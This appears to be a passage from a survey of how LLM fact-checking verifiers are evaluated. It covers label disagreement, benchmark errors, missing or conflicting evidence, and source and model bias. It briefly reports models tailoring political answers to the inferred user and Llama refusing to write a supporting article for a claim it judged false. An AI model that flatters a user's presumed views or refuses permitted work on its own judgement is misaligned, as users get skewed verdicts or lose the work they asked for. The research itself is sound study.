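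The specialists' chance-corrected agreement (alpha) was 0.39, with a 95 percent interval from 0.26 to 0.51. If each specialist called about a fifth of the claims false, an alpha of 0.39 means they agreed on roughly 80 percent of the claims. The experts' agreement on whether an answer was politically neutral was higher, at 0.72.

The specialists had also recorded their reasons, which showed that most disagreements were about how strictly to apply the standard. For example, one claim was that most states openly say the UN Security Council's structure has a serious legitimacy deficit. Two specialists could find the same government statements and disagree about whether they were enough to establish "most".

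The automated judge used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 and could search the web. It matched the final label for 74 percent of the claims, and its F1 score, averaged over the two labels, was 0.69. The published averages imply that it flagged about 77 percent of the claims labelled false, but also about 27 percent of those labelled true. Only about half of the claims it flagged were ones the experts had labelled false.

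Forum AI then had a senior fact-checker review more than 200 claims that the judge had called false and the experts had called true. In 60 percent of these cases, the judge was right or had identified a real ambiguity in the claim. For example, one answer said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, although some remained. Wilde and colleagues added the flags that the experts had agreed with from the start and concluded that about 85 percent of the judge's flags were correct or defensible.

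The review found errors in the experts' labels, but the 85 percent overstates the judge's accuracy. It combines correct flags with ambiguous cases, which count as true under the labelling rules, so a judge that follows those rules should not flag them. The review also covered only one kind of disagreement. Nobody reports a similar check of claims that the judge passed and the experts called false, where the judge might have done worse.

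It is also unclear where the reviewed claims came from. A judge that matches 74 percent of about 300 labels makes roughly 78 errors in total, counting both kinds, so most of the 200 cases must have come from outside the test set. The 85 percent figure is possible only if the experts agreed with about 63 percent of the judge's flags from the start, which is more than the test results suggest.

Wilde and colleagues then used the judge to compare four chatbots on 3,135 questions. It called between 0.85 and 4.3 percent of the chatbots' claims false. These rates would have been far higher if the judge had wrongly flagged 27 percent of true claims, as it did on the test. The test claims were probably much harder to judge than typical ones, or the judge was working differently. We can therefore learn little about its errors in ordinary use from its error rates on the test.

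ChatGPT, running GPT-5.5, had the lowest rate, and GPT-5.5 is also one of the two models in the judge. ChatGPT may have been the most accurate chatbot, but a judge built on the same model is also more likely to make the same mistakes. Comparing the judge's verdicts with human labels separately for each chatbot would help distinguish these explanations.

A verifier can often raise its score by learning how strictly the labellers judge claims. *Beyond Verdicts* tests models on 84 false claims that misrepresent a scientific study. Given the full study, GPT-5 called 33 percent of the claims incorrect with a short prompt and 75 percent with more detailed fact-checking instructions. Since every claim was false, the test doesn't measure how many true claims the stricter instructions would have made GPT-5 reject.

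A model and an expert can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. With the detailed instructions, GPT-5 reached the right verdict with reasoning that matched the human expert's for only 32 percent of the claims. Most of its other arguments passed a check for whether they were grounded in the study and sufficient for the verdict, so a different reason is often acceptable. But the agreement rate alone doesn't show whether a correct verdict came from a good alternative argument or from luck.

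### Chatbots and fact-checkers on X

Users on X ask chatbots to check posts, and researchers have compared the chatbots with professional fact-checkers and the fact-checkers with one another. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) examines more than 1.5 million English-language requests made to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025.

They also hired three professional fact-checkers to rate a sample of posts. According to the latest figures, which Wack and Warren cite, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time on 188 posts, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3 percent of the time. The 1.4-point gap is well within sampling error.

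An earlier version of *@Grok Is This True?* reported worse results for the chatbots. On 100 posts, the Grok bot agreed with fact-checkers 54.5 percent of the time and Perplexity 57.7 percent, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0 percent of the time. Versions of Grok that the researchers accessed directly rather than through X did better than the bot. The change in the figures may therefore come partly from testing a different system, as well as from the later version's larger sample.

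The human figure is close to the 63 percent for an average pair of freelancers in the study by Allen and colleagues. It makes it more natural to read 57.9 percent as meaning that Grok-3 disagreed with fact-checkers about as often as another fact-checker would. Without that comparison, a reader might conclude that Grok-3 was wrong about four posts in ten.

This doesn't establish that Grok-3 is as accurate as a fact-checker. Under the simple formula, equal agreement rates imply equal accuracy only if labels are true or false and errors are independent. Shared mistakes raise fact-checkers' agreement with one another, so a chatbot could match their agreement rate while being more accurate than they are. It could also match that rate by repeating their mistakes.

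Agreement among humans is not an upper limit for a verifier either. If fact-checkers make independent mistakes on true-or-false claims, a perfect verifier will agree with them more often than they agree with one another.

People can also disagree about how to label a chatbot's reply. In Wack and Warren's study, two people read 100 of Grok's replies and sorted its verdicts into true, false, mixed or declined, without judging the original claims themselves. They agreed on 84 percent of the replies. When both chose true or false, they agreed on 99 percent, so nearly all the disagreement was over whether a reply was definite or mixed.

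### Wrong and ambiguous labels in benchmarks

Benchmarks for verifiers have the same problem, and many researchers reuse the labels without checking them. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, collected 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks. Each example pairs a statement with a document, and the verifier must decide whether the document supports the statement. It doesn't need to search for evidence.

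The researchers had four language models judge every example, then selected those where at least one model rejected the human label. Another model screened the models' explanations for completeness, logical coherence and faithfulness. This left 344 disputes with a plausible argument against the label. Two of the researchers examined each dispute, which took about four minutes. If both accepted the model's reasoning and neither saw anything debatable, they marked the original label as wrong.

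| Outcome | Disputes | Share of the 344 |
|---|---|---|
| Original label wrong | 117 | 34% |
| Ambiguous | 159 | 46% |
| Model wrong | 68 | 20% |

Wrong and ambiguous labels make up about 16 percent of the 1,749 examples. Some of the ambiguity came from missing background knowledge. In one example, a model treated "Red Devils" and "United" as names for the same football club, Manchester United. An annotator who didn't know the nickname could reasonably have decided that the document did not support the statement. Other cases involved rounding, such as whether a document that gives 1000.3 supports a statement that gives 1000.

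Seo and colleagues warn against applying the 16 percent to the original benchmarks. They had already used a model to discard statements that seemed unverifiable, about 42 percent of the total, so ambiguity is probably more common in the original data. They also didn't inspect the other 1,405 examples, so any wrong label that all four models accepted stayed in the benchmark.

Correcting the labels and removing ambiguous examples changed the ranking of the verifiers. MiniCheck, a small model trained specifically for this task, fell from second of nine to fifth, while OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second. The researchers excluded the four models used to find the disputed labels from this ranking, which removes the most obvious bias. A weaker bias may remain, because the corrections came only from cases where the answers of large general-purpose models differed from the labels. Other models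 of that type probably gave the same answers in many of these cases, so the corrections probably helped their scores more than MiniCheck's.

On the ambiguous examples, o1 scored 9.4 against the original labels, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 13.5. Seo and colleagues suggest that this is because different benchmarks label ambiguous cases differently. But the way the examples were selected must also be part of the reason, since each was included because at least one model had rejected its label. A better sign of real ambiguity is that o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed on 85 percent of the clear examples but only 69 percent of the ambiguous ones.

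Eleven of the 14 benchmarks also make up LLM-AggreFact, a public leaderboard for verifiers. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that the leaderboard's five best published systems scored between 78.5 and 79.5 in November 2026. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims a verifier accepts and the share of unsupported claims it catches. Hobbs and Hinson's company sells a competing system, which scored 79.51 with a margin of error of about one point either way, so the ranking of the top systems is not reliable.

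The leading systems all scored about 60 on the ExpertQA dataset, where guessing would score 50. After Seo and colleagues filtered the dataset's statements and corrected its labels, o1, a 2024 model, scored 84 on a small sample. The two scores use different measures, and the filter may have removed difficult statements as well as vague ones. Still, a gap this large suggests that much of ExpertQA's difficulty comes from vague statements and wrong labels, which a better verifier could not overcome.

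Verifiers with similar scores can also differ in strictness. On a sample of 2,992 claims, Hobbs and Hinson compared two of the models in their system, which scored 78.7 and 79.6. The first accepted 90 percent of the supported claims and caught 68 percent of the unsupported ones, while the second accepted 80 percent and caught 80 percent. The first therefore raised fewer false flags but missed more errors, so a developer's choice between them would depend on which mistake they most want to avoid.

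### When reviewing only the disagreements is fair

Reviewing disagreements is an efficient way to tell which of two sets of labels is better, as the SAFE calculation shows. For true-or-false claims, it is also fair if the reviewers take a random sample of disagreements in both directions, apply the original labellers' rule, and don't know which label came from the verifier.

Reviewing only the disagreements can overstate the verifier's accuracy. Suppose a verifier matches 75 of 100 labels, and reviewers side with it in 15 of the 25 disagreements. Its score rises to 90 percent, but if 6 of the 75 unreviewed labels are also wrong, its real accuracy is 84 percent. This kind of review can never lower the score, because reviewers see only claims already counted as the verifier's errors. Checking a random sample of the agreements too would correct this and show how many errors the verifier shares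 with the labellers.

Explanations can also bias the review. In Seo and colleagues' study, a screening step removed the model's weaker arguments, and reviewers then read its remaining reasoning and decided whether it was correct. The original annotators had no comparable chance to defend their labels. An explanation can help a reviewer notice decisive evidence, but a fluent one can also make a doubtful verdict look better than it is. To reduce this bias, reviewers could reach their own verdict before seeing either side's argument.

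How much these choices matter depends on the kind of disagreement. If the verifier and the annotator give different dates for a treaty, a reviewer can look up the right one, but if they disagree about whether the evidence supports "most states", the result depends on how strict the reviewer is. Seo and colleagues limited this problem by putting ambiguous cases in a separate category. By their count, the models were right in 34 percent of the disputes. Counting every ambiguous case as a defensible judgement by the models, as Forum AI did for its judge, would have raised the figure to 80 percent.

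## Where reference sources run out or conflict

Some claims are hard to check, however good the verifier is, because the sources are missing, unreadable, out of date or contradictory. Each problem calls for a different response.

### Four problems with sources

Sometimes no source exists. Suppose a model writes that a village baker learned a recipe from her grandmother. The baker knows whether this is true, but if nobody wrote down where she learned it, a search can't verify the claim.

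In other cases a source exists, but the verifier can't read it. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition between fact-checking systems. The organisers gathered about 1,019 web addresses per claim but got usable text from only 593. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition on claims that combine text and images. One team in that competition found empty entries in the evidence collection, mostly from sites that restrict access, for example by requiring a login. The team collected the pages again with software that operates a real web browser and gained 24 percent more text about the written part of the claims. A verifier may also be unable to read a source's language, as when only Hindi newspapers give the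 time and street of a car crash in Kanpur.

Other sources were correct when published but are now out of date, such as a 2021 page that names Elizabeth II as the British monarch. A verifier that relied on that page would mark the true claim that Charles III is king as false, and its verdict would not show that evidence was lacking.

Finally, good sources can contradict one another. Two competent research teams may publish different death tolls for the same heatwave because they disagree about how many people would have died anyway. More generally, *ConflictScore* (2026) cites a finding that 25 percent of open-domain questions, which can be about any subject, bring up contradictory evidence even when the question is unambiguous.

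### "No evidence found" is different from "false"

Whether a search finds support for a claim depends on the search as well as the claim. Xie and Ni (2026) point out in *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* that a fact can look unsupported in one search channel when another supports it.

How much an empty search should count against a claim depends on how likely the search was to succeed if the claim were true. Let *t* be the share of claims that are true and *r* the share of true claims for which the search finds support. If the search never finds support for a false claim, then the probability that a claim is true after an empty search is

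$$\frac{t(1-r)}{t(1-r) + (1-t)}$$

Suppose 90 percent of a model's claims are true. For a subject that newspapers cover closely, such as the resignations of senators, the search might find support for 95 percent of the true claims. A claim for which it finds no support is then only 31 percent likely to be true. For the history of village schools, the search might find support for only 30 percent of the true claims, and a claim for which it finds no support is then 86 percent likely to be true.

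A verifier with only two labels, such as VeriScore, can't show this difference. The system in *CoVer* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) returns "refuted" even when the evidence it selects neither establishes nor contradicts a claim.

Counting unsupported claims as errors can greatly lower a model's score. Suppose a model makes 100 claims, of which 4 are false, and the search finds support for 80 of the 96 true ones. A two-label verifier would report 20 errors, although 16 of those claims are true. With a third label, it could mark false claims as refuted where it found contrary evidence and list the rest as unresolved. The developer would then know that most of the 20 need a better source before anyone blames the model.

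### One claim with several verdicts

Evidence can also seem to conflict because a claim is vague. On November 2, 2020, US congressman Morgan Griffith claimed that the country had succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions "in previous years". Akhtar and colleagues use this claim to illustrate the label "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". The annotators found that total US greenhouse gas emissions fell from 7,371 million metric tons in 2007 to 6,472 million in 2017, but they also found an estimate that carbon dioxide emissions rose by 3.4 percent in 2018.

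The verdict depends on what Griffith meant.

| Reading of the claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions were lower in 2017 than in 2007 | Down 12% | Supported |
| Emissions fell from 2017 to 2018 | Carbon dioxide up about 3.4% | Refuted |
| Emissions were lower in 2018 than in 2007 | Down about 9%, if other gases rose as fast as carbon dioxide | Supported |
| Government policy reduced emissions | No figures on causes | Not enough evidence |

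The figures are compatible because they cover different years, and the last one covers only carbon dioxide. They appear to conflict because of the missing dates and the word "succeeded", which may give someone credit for the fall. Claims about unemployment have the same problem. "Unemployment has fallen" can be true of the past year but false of the past month, and its truth can also depend on whether the figure includes people who have stopped looking for work.

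A verifier could avoid the problem by writing out each reading and giving a verdict on each.

### What different conflicts call for

The emissions claim needed a date and a measure, but other conflicts need different treatment.

| Cause of the conflict | Example | What the verifier should do |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Two pages name different prime ministers | Use the source that fits the date of the claim |
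| Definition | One unemployment rate counts people who have given up looking for work | State the definition, or give a verdict for each |
| Measurement | Two surveys estimate the same number of jobs differently | Report the range, and refute only claims outside it |
| Expert dispute | Economists disagree about the effects of national debt | Report the dispute and the main positions |
| Error or falsehood | A newspaper misprints a year and others copy it | Trace the figure to its origin and discard the error |

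"Conflicting evidence" is the right final verdict mainly when experts disagree or measurements leave the answer open. When sources conflict for other reasons, such as a misprinted year, a careful checker can usually reach a more definite verdict. Using the label for a misprint would treat the wrong year as equally credible as the right one. In an expert dispute, though, a verdict that chose one side would hide real uncertainty.

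Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, sort conflicts between retrieved sources into types and specify how a model should respond to each. They built a benchmark, CONFLICTS, in which experts labelled the type of conflict. Models often failed to respond appropriately. Prompting them to reason explicitly about a possible conflict helped considerably but left much room for improvement.

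One reason may be that models apply the same rule of thumb to different kinds of conflict. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) describes an experiment with artificial cases in which written summaries, numerical data and an outside tool's output supported incompatible conclusions. Models followed the more recent evidence more consistently than they followed explicit information about which source was reliable. Preferring recent evidence makes sense when a fact has changed, but it also favors a later, worse survey over a careful earlier one.

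### Scores on the hard verdicts

Fact-checking systems have done very badly on claims whose correct label is "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence". None of the seven systems in the second AVeriTeC shared task scored above 0.1 on either. They averaged 0.03 and 0.02, compared with 0.22 for supported claims and 0.28 for refuted ones.

All these scores are low partly because a verdict counted only if the system had also retrieved enough of the annotators' evidence. The systems also had to use open models that fit on one graphics card and average no more than a minute per claim. The hard classes were also small. Only 17 of the 1,000 test claims had the label "conflicting", so the best score on that class, 0.06, amounts to about one claim.

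A small human check suggests that the systems had trouble judging evidence as well as retrieving it. Evaluators read the same evidence that the systems had retrieved and chose their own verdicts. The systems had answered "supported" or "refuted" in 88 percent of the cases where evaluators judged the evidence conflicting, and in 70 percent of those where they judged it insufficient.

The 2026 competition on text and images allowed larger models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. The winning system scored 0.65 on supported claims and 0.57 on refuted ones. It scored 0.29 on conflicting claims, but that was only about two of seven claims, and every other system scored zero. On claims with not enough evidence, the winner scored zero and the organisers' simple baseline scored highest, at 0.19. Cao and colleagues attribute the poor results in these two categories partly to the small number of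 claims and partly to the difficulty of reasoning about conflicting or insufficient evidence.

Developers also have little to gain from getting these claims right. In the AVeriTeC test, a system that never used the labels "Not Enough Evidence" and "Conflicting Evidence/Cherrypicking" could lose at most 5.9 percentage points of accuracy, and some teams left them out.

The benchmark probably contains fewer contested claims than fact-checkers meet in practice. For each test claim, one annotator gathered evidence and chose a verdict, and another chose a verdict from that evidence alone. If they disagreed, two more annotators tried again. If the second pair also disagreed, the organisers discarded the claim. The remaining labels are better supported as a result, but the process removes some of the claims on which careful people differ.

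The "conflicting" label is also unclear. Usmanova and colleagues point out that it covers both whether the evidence is contradictory and whether the speaker has selected only the evidence that suits them. A claim can be cherry-picked even when the evidence consistently contradicts the impression it gives. In their tests, most models had an F1 below 0.20 on this label. They also had two Claude models review 40 errors from four benchmarks. Both attributed 38 percent of the errors to a wrong or debatable label, and the debatable AVeriTeC cases were mostly on the border between "conflicting" and "refuted".

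### One-sided verdicts on complete evidence

A system that finds only one side of a conflict is unlikely to report the conflict. To avoid this problem, *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) gave models the annotators' own evidence for 285 AVeriTeC claims, 150 of them labeled "conflicting". The prompt explained that label in detail, told the models not to choose a side in such cases, and included three worked examples.

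| Model | Chose a side on conflicting claims | Chose a side on claims with insufficient evidence | Correct on supported and refuted claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29% | 9% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% | 20% | 87% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48% | 29% | 79% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21% | 20% | 68% |

Mistral Small 4 was the least likely to label conflicting claims as supported or refuted, but it also labeled 18 percent of the supported and refuted claims as conflicting. Only 35 claims had insufficient evidence, so the second column of percentages is imprecise.

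The instructions made a large difference. With a neutral prompt that only named the four labels, the models chose a side on 59 to 64 percent of the conflicting claims. The available labels mattered even more. A panel of three older models chose a side on 89 percent of these claims when "conflicting" was not an option, and on 19 percent when Xu added that label and the detailed instructions.

Two models often recognised a conflict when asked about it directly. In a new conversation, Xu showed each model the same claim and evidence and asked only whether the evidence contained both substantial support and substantial opposition. GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes for 29 of the 44 conflicting claims on which it had chosen a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 28 of 45. Both rarely said yes when the evidence was one-sided. The question may have drawn their attention to the conflict, so this doesn't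 show that they had noticed it when they gave their verdicts. The other two models failed a validity check for this test.

Asking this question separately could therefore catch some one-sided verdicts. A confidence threshold would catch few without also rejecting many correct verdicts, because the older panel's average confidence was 0.90 when it wrongly chose a side and 0.93 when it was right to choose one. Letting a single vote for "conflicting" decide the verdict helped more. The panel then identified 89 percent of the conflicting claims instead of 77 percent, but its accuracy on supported and refuted claims fell from 78 to 67 percent.

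Some of the models' one-sided verdicts may be reasonable. One claim was "face masks cause hypoxia", a shortage of oxygen in the body. The annotators' evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a caveat about lung disease patients who wear N95 masks for long periods. The older panel answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96. Many fact-checkers might agree, since the claim seems to be about masks in general. Xu planned an independent human check of the labels but did not complete it, so the percentages measure disagreement with AVeriTeC's annotators rather than pure error rates.

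Xu also argues that missing and conflicting evidence need different remedies. A better search may find missing evidence, but it can't help a judge that already has evidence on both sides and uses only one side.

### Choosing the stronger side

Many systems try to resolve a conflict instead of reporting it. CoVer asks a model whether each piece of evidence supports or refutes the claim, and to rate its quality in four ways: how directly it addresses the claim, whether details such as names, dates and numbers match, how reliable the source seems, and how much factual content it has. The average of the four ratings is a quality score *q* between 0 and 1. CoVer then adds up the scores on each side:

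$$A_{\text{support}} = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{support}} q_i \qquad A_{\text{refute}} = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{refute}} q_i$$

The side with the larger total wins, and a tie counts as "refuted." Because the formula adds scores instead of averaging them, three weak supporting pages with scores of 0.3 would outweigh one strong refuting page with a score of 0.8. A later filter drops pages below a minimum quality, and a final check can change "supported" to "refuted" but not the reverse.

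Zhang and colleagues tested CoVer on posts from X, where volunteers write notes about doubtful posts and other users rate the notes. They collected 33,686 posts for which volunteers disagreed in their notes about whether the post was misleading. The correct verdict was "refuted" if users had rated a critical note helpful, and "supported" if they had rejected every critical note and most of the notes defended the post. These labels record what the raters accepted, which is not always true.

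CoVer's accuracy was 86.0 percent. The best rival, Confact, which accounts for each source's credibility, scored 82.8 percent, and the difference was not statistically significant. But 81.5 percent of the posts were labeled "refuted", so a program that rejected every post would have done almost as well. The published averages imply that CoVer gave the right verdict on about 99 percent of the refuted posts but only 30 percent of the supported ones. Confact's figures were about 87 and 65 percent. CoVer's higher accuracy therefore came from its strong tendency to reject posts, and a developer who wanted to limit false flags would do better with Confact.

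Having models debate the evidence did not solve the problem either. MADAM-RAG, which does this, had an F1 of 47.7, averaged over the two labels, compared with 44.9 for rejecting every post. CoVer scored 68.0 and Confact 73.4. All these systems used GPT-4o, so newer models might do better.

The most common kind of disagreement, 33 percent of those Zhang and colleagues classified, was about whether a post needed a note at all. Evidence about the post's accuracy can't settle that question.

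### Breaking news and regional coverage

Recent events may be especially hard to check, since few sources exist at first and early reports often change. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen et al., 2026) tested how well six chatbots with web search could answer questions about that day's news. For 14 days in February 2026, a model wrote 25 questions a day from the articles of each of six BBC services (English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish), 2,100 in all. Each question had five possible answers and was about a detail such as a number, a place or a quotation.

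| Chatbot | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.0% |

Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the questions, so its small lead over Grok 4 may mean little. On a separate day, the chatbots had to answer without a list of options, and accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percent on average. The scores still show that newness is no great obstacle to checking a claim when a prominent outlet has covered the event. The results depended heavily on search. In a smaller test, turning it off lowered accuracy from 89–97 percent to 51–61 percent.

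In the 2026 competition on text and images, most systems did better on claims from after January 2025 than on older ones. The winner scored 0.73 on the newer claims and 0.53 on the older ones. Cao and colleagues suggest that evidence about recent events is easier to find, but there were only 22 newer claims.

Language made more difference than recency. The chatbots answered 79 percent of the Hindi questions correctly, compared with 89 to 91 percent in the other languages. They wrote fluent Hindi, but they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and the English sources often gave different details. One question was about when and where on VIP Road in Kanpur a Lamborghini had crashed. If a model got the correct time from a Hindi newspaper, a verifier that searched mainly in English might find the wrong time or none at all, and flag the claim.

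Standard benchmarks reveal little about this weakness. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) notes that FEVER, AVeriTeC and similar datasets provide clean, complete evidence. The BBC is also an unusually easy source to find, so the chatbots would probably do worse on news that only a small local outlet had reported.

More than 70 percent of the chatbots' errors came from finding the wrong source or no relevant one. When they found a correct source, they almost always gave the right answer. But each question came from a single BBC article, whose answer was counted as correct. If another outlet reported a different number of detainees or casualties, a chatbot that relied on it would be marked wrong, even if nobody yet knew which number was right. Some of these errors may therefore reflect conflicts between sources.

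Suzgun and colleagues also changed details in some questions to introduce false premises. Chatbots that had answered 88 to 96 percent of ordinary questions correctly got only 19 to 70 percent of these right, and the most easily misled one accepted the false premise 64 percent of the time. A verifier is often in a similar position, because its first search query about a false claim may contain the error.

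## How bias in the sources enters the verdict

If a verifier's mistakes are random, they roughly balance out across the two sides of a dispute. Bias is a tendency to err in one direction, so checking more claims doesn't remove it. Bias can enter before the verifier reads any evidence, because the wording of a search affects what it finds.

### Search results and reliability lists

Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, tested this with HerO, a system that has a language model write an imaginary fact-checking article about a claim and then looks for real documents that resemble it. For each of 500 AVeriTeC claims, they had Llama 3.1 8B write one article supporting the claim, one refuting it and one giving both sides. The supporting and refuting articles led to rather different evidence. Of all the documents found with either one, only about 42 percent were found with both.

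The final verdicts changed little. Perhaps the search found the decisive passages every time, or they had little effect on the judge's output. But Llama sometimes refused to write the supporting article, apparently because it judged the claim false. A verifier built this way would search less thoroughly for evidence against its initial judgment.

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) describes a left-leaning and a right-leaning AI fact-checker, each built to use only certain websites. Each one's accuracy depended partly on which sites it could use, and access to a fact-checking site improved it.

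Developers who want to limit a search to good outlets can use a reliability list, such as NewsGuard's or Media Bias/Fact Check's. Different lists can support the same broad conclusions. *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites* reports that Republican politicians in the US increasingly linked to untrustworthy sites. When the researchers replaced NewsGuard's ratings with an independently compiled list, the share of Republicans' links that went to such sites still rose, from 5.9 percent in 2016–2018 to 11.3 percent in 2020–2022, while the Democrats' share stayed below 1 percent.

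Two lists can still share assumptions about what makes an outlet reliable. An outlet's rating also doesn't measure the accuracy of each of its claims, and in NewsBench, source quality and factual accuracy diverged.

A list of approved outlets can bias the results even if every outlet on it is accurate. Suppose a model makes 100 claims about each of two subjects, and 90 of each 100 are true. The approved outlets have reported 90 percent of the true claims about the first subject but only 70 percent of the true claims about the second. A verifier that counts unsupported claims as errors would report 19 errors on the first subject and 37 on the second, although the model was equally accurate on both.

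Some verifiers let a language model decide which outlets to trust. *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) compared three models' ratings of news outlets with the NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check lists, and found that the models associated credibility with particular features of language. An unreliable site could exploit this by imitating the style of a reliable one.

### Encyclopedias and fact-checkers

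FActScore uses Wikipedia as its only source, so it inherits Wikipedia's gaps. Wikipedia is likely to record a president's early jobs but not a village mayor's. Its rules require editors to rely on published sources, so subjects that the press neglects tend to get little coverage there too. An article can also be accurate but lopsided. If it describes a politician's scandals at length and the politician's laws in one sentence, a verifier will find support for more of the claims about the scandals.

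Verifiers that learn from published fact checks inherit the fact-checkers' focus. Greene, Pisharody and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checks focus on famous politicians, not partisans*, counted PolitiFact's checks of every member of the US Congress from 2018 to 2021. One fifth of the members received 90 percent of the checks, and most members received none. Senator Bernie Sanders received more than all the members from 22 states combined. Greene and colleagues warn that a verifier built on these checks may do badly on claims by less prominent politicians if those politicians make different kinds of claims.

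Fact-checkers may also have political leanings. *FACTors* (2025) used a language model trained to detect political bias to score the articles of many fact-checking organisations. More leaned left than right, though a substantial number leaned right. This is weak evidence, because the model scores the wording of an article, and an article that corrects a conservative politician may look left-leaning even if the correction is accurate.

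### What the verifier already believes

The judge model's own training can also bias its verdicts. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) tested how models respond to questions that contain false claims about German parties. A GPT model rejected claims about the far-right AfD more often than claims about other parties, even when it had little knowledge of the subject. These rejections were correct because the claims were false, but the same tendency could lead a verifier to reject true claims about the AfD. Safety training could produce this tendency even if the model has no general political preference.

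Tests of a model's political opinions are a poor guide to its verdicts, partly because the results depend heavily on how the test is set up. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* describes a 2026 Washington Post investigation in which five of six chatbots mostly leaned left. A rebuttal on the forum LessWrong, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, repeated the test under different conditions. The Post found that Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-wing arguments on 43 percent of the questions. The figure was 38 percent in the replication, 17 percent without the word limit, 9 percent without any of the Post's background instructions, and zero when fringe questions were also left out.

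A model's answers can also depend on who seems to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), six models leaned left by default but shifted right when the prompt described the user as a conservative Republican. A verifier that behaved this way could give different users different verdicts on the same claim.

A more direct test of bias keeps the claim fixed and changes only who makes it. In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) attached PolitiFact claims to invented social media accounts that differed only in the owner's job, such as line cook or accountant. One widely reused training recipe made models more likely to doubt people in lower-status jobs, by less than one percentage point, but Meta's training of the same base model did not. The researchers then tested seven commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google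 on 800 claims, and none doubted lower-status posters more.

The poster's record did affect all seven models. They judged a new claim more likely to be false if the account had two earlier posts that had been rated false. For the six models that gave a rating out of 100, the increase was 1.3 to 7.0 points. A poor record is relevant evidence, but using it carries any bias in the earlier ratings into the new verdict.

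### Agreement with trusted publishers

Any choice of sources can introduce bias. One response is to state openly whose judgement the verifier follows. In 2023, Bashlovkina and colleagues proposed measuring trusted source alignment, a model's tendency to agree with trusted publishers on uncertain or controversial matters. Their trusted publishers were fact-checkers that had signed the code of the International Fact-Checking Network, which reviews its members every year for non-partisanship, fairness and openness about their sources, funding and methods.

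Each prompt in the test contains a date, a country and a claim phrased as "Is it true that…?" The model's answer is then compared with the publisher's ruling. The largest of three PaLM-2 models from Google matched 83 percent of the "true" rulings and 77 percent of the "false" ones.

The case for this approach is mostly practical. Somebody has to settle the gold label, and a certified publisher explains its ruling and can correct it. Anyone can also inspect the standard, whereas a verifier that searches the whole web relies on sources that nobody chose. Good sources also improve accuracy. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* found that high-quality, selected evidence helped models more than built-in web search or extra reasoning.

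The main objection to scoring a model on its agreement with trusted publishers is that it loses points when it is right and the publisher is wrong. Bashlovkina and colleagues acknowledge that trusted publishers make mistakes. They would also prefer a list that reflects a consensus of publishers rather than certification by one organisation. Even then, the trusted publishers would still disagree at times, since professional fact-checkers often choose different ratings.

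The main test also leaves out every claim rated something other than true or false, such as partly true. Fact-checkers agree least on these other ratings, so a high score is weak evidence of how a model handles contested claims.

The score also depends on how the user asks. With the neutral question, the middle-sized PaLM-2 model rejected 33 percent of the true claims. When the user said they had seen the claim somewhere and asked if it was likely to be true, the model rejected 44 percent. When asked to explain why a claim was true, it agreed with more than 80 percent of the false ones.

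Trusted source alignment is a useful measurement if developers report it under that name and list the publishers. Reporting it as truthfulness hides any bias the publishers share, because the test marks answers with that bias as correct.

### Truthfulness data and political lean

A model might also pick up a political lean from data with almost no politics in it. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, studied reward models, which score texts so that developers can train other models to produce high-scoring ones. They trained reward models to score true statements above false ones, using four datasets:

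- FEVER, with facts about people, places and other subjects from Wikipedia
- SciQ, with science questions
- TruthfulQA, with questions designed to elicit false answers
- 4,000 obvious facts and falsehoods written by language models

The researchers found that political content made up about 2 percent of TruthfulQA and less than 1 percent of the other datasets, and they removed it. They trained three sizes of the open model Pythia on each dataset and repeated each of the 12 combinations five times with different splits of the data.

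They then had the reward models score 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. The left-leaning statements got higher average scores in 11 of the 12 combinations, and the gap usually grew with model size. The left lean was strong on climate, energy and labour unions, but right-leaning statements scored higher on taxes and the death penalty.

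One possible explanation is style. If false statements and right-leaning statements both used "not" more often, for example, a model might learn to give both lower scores. To test this, Fulay and colleagues trained a simple model that could use only short runs of words. It showed a similar lean on the machine-written facts but not on the other three datasets, so style probably explains only part of the result.

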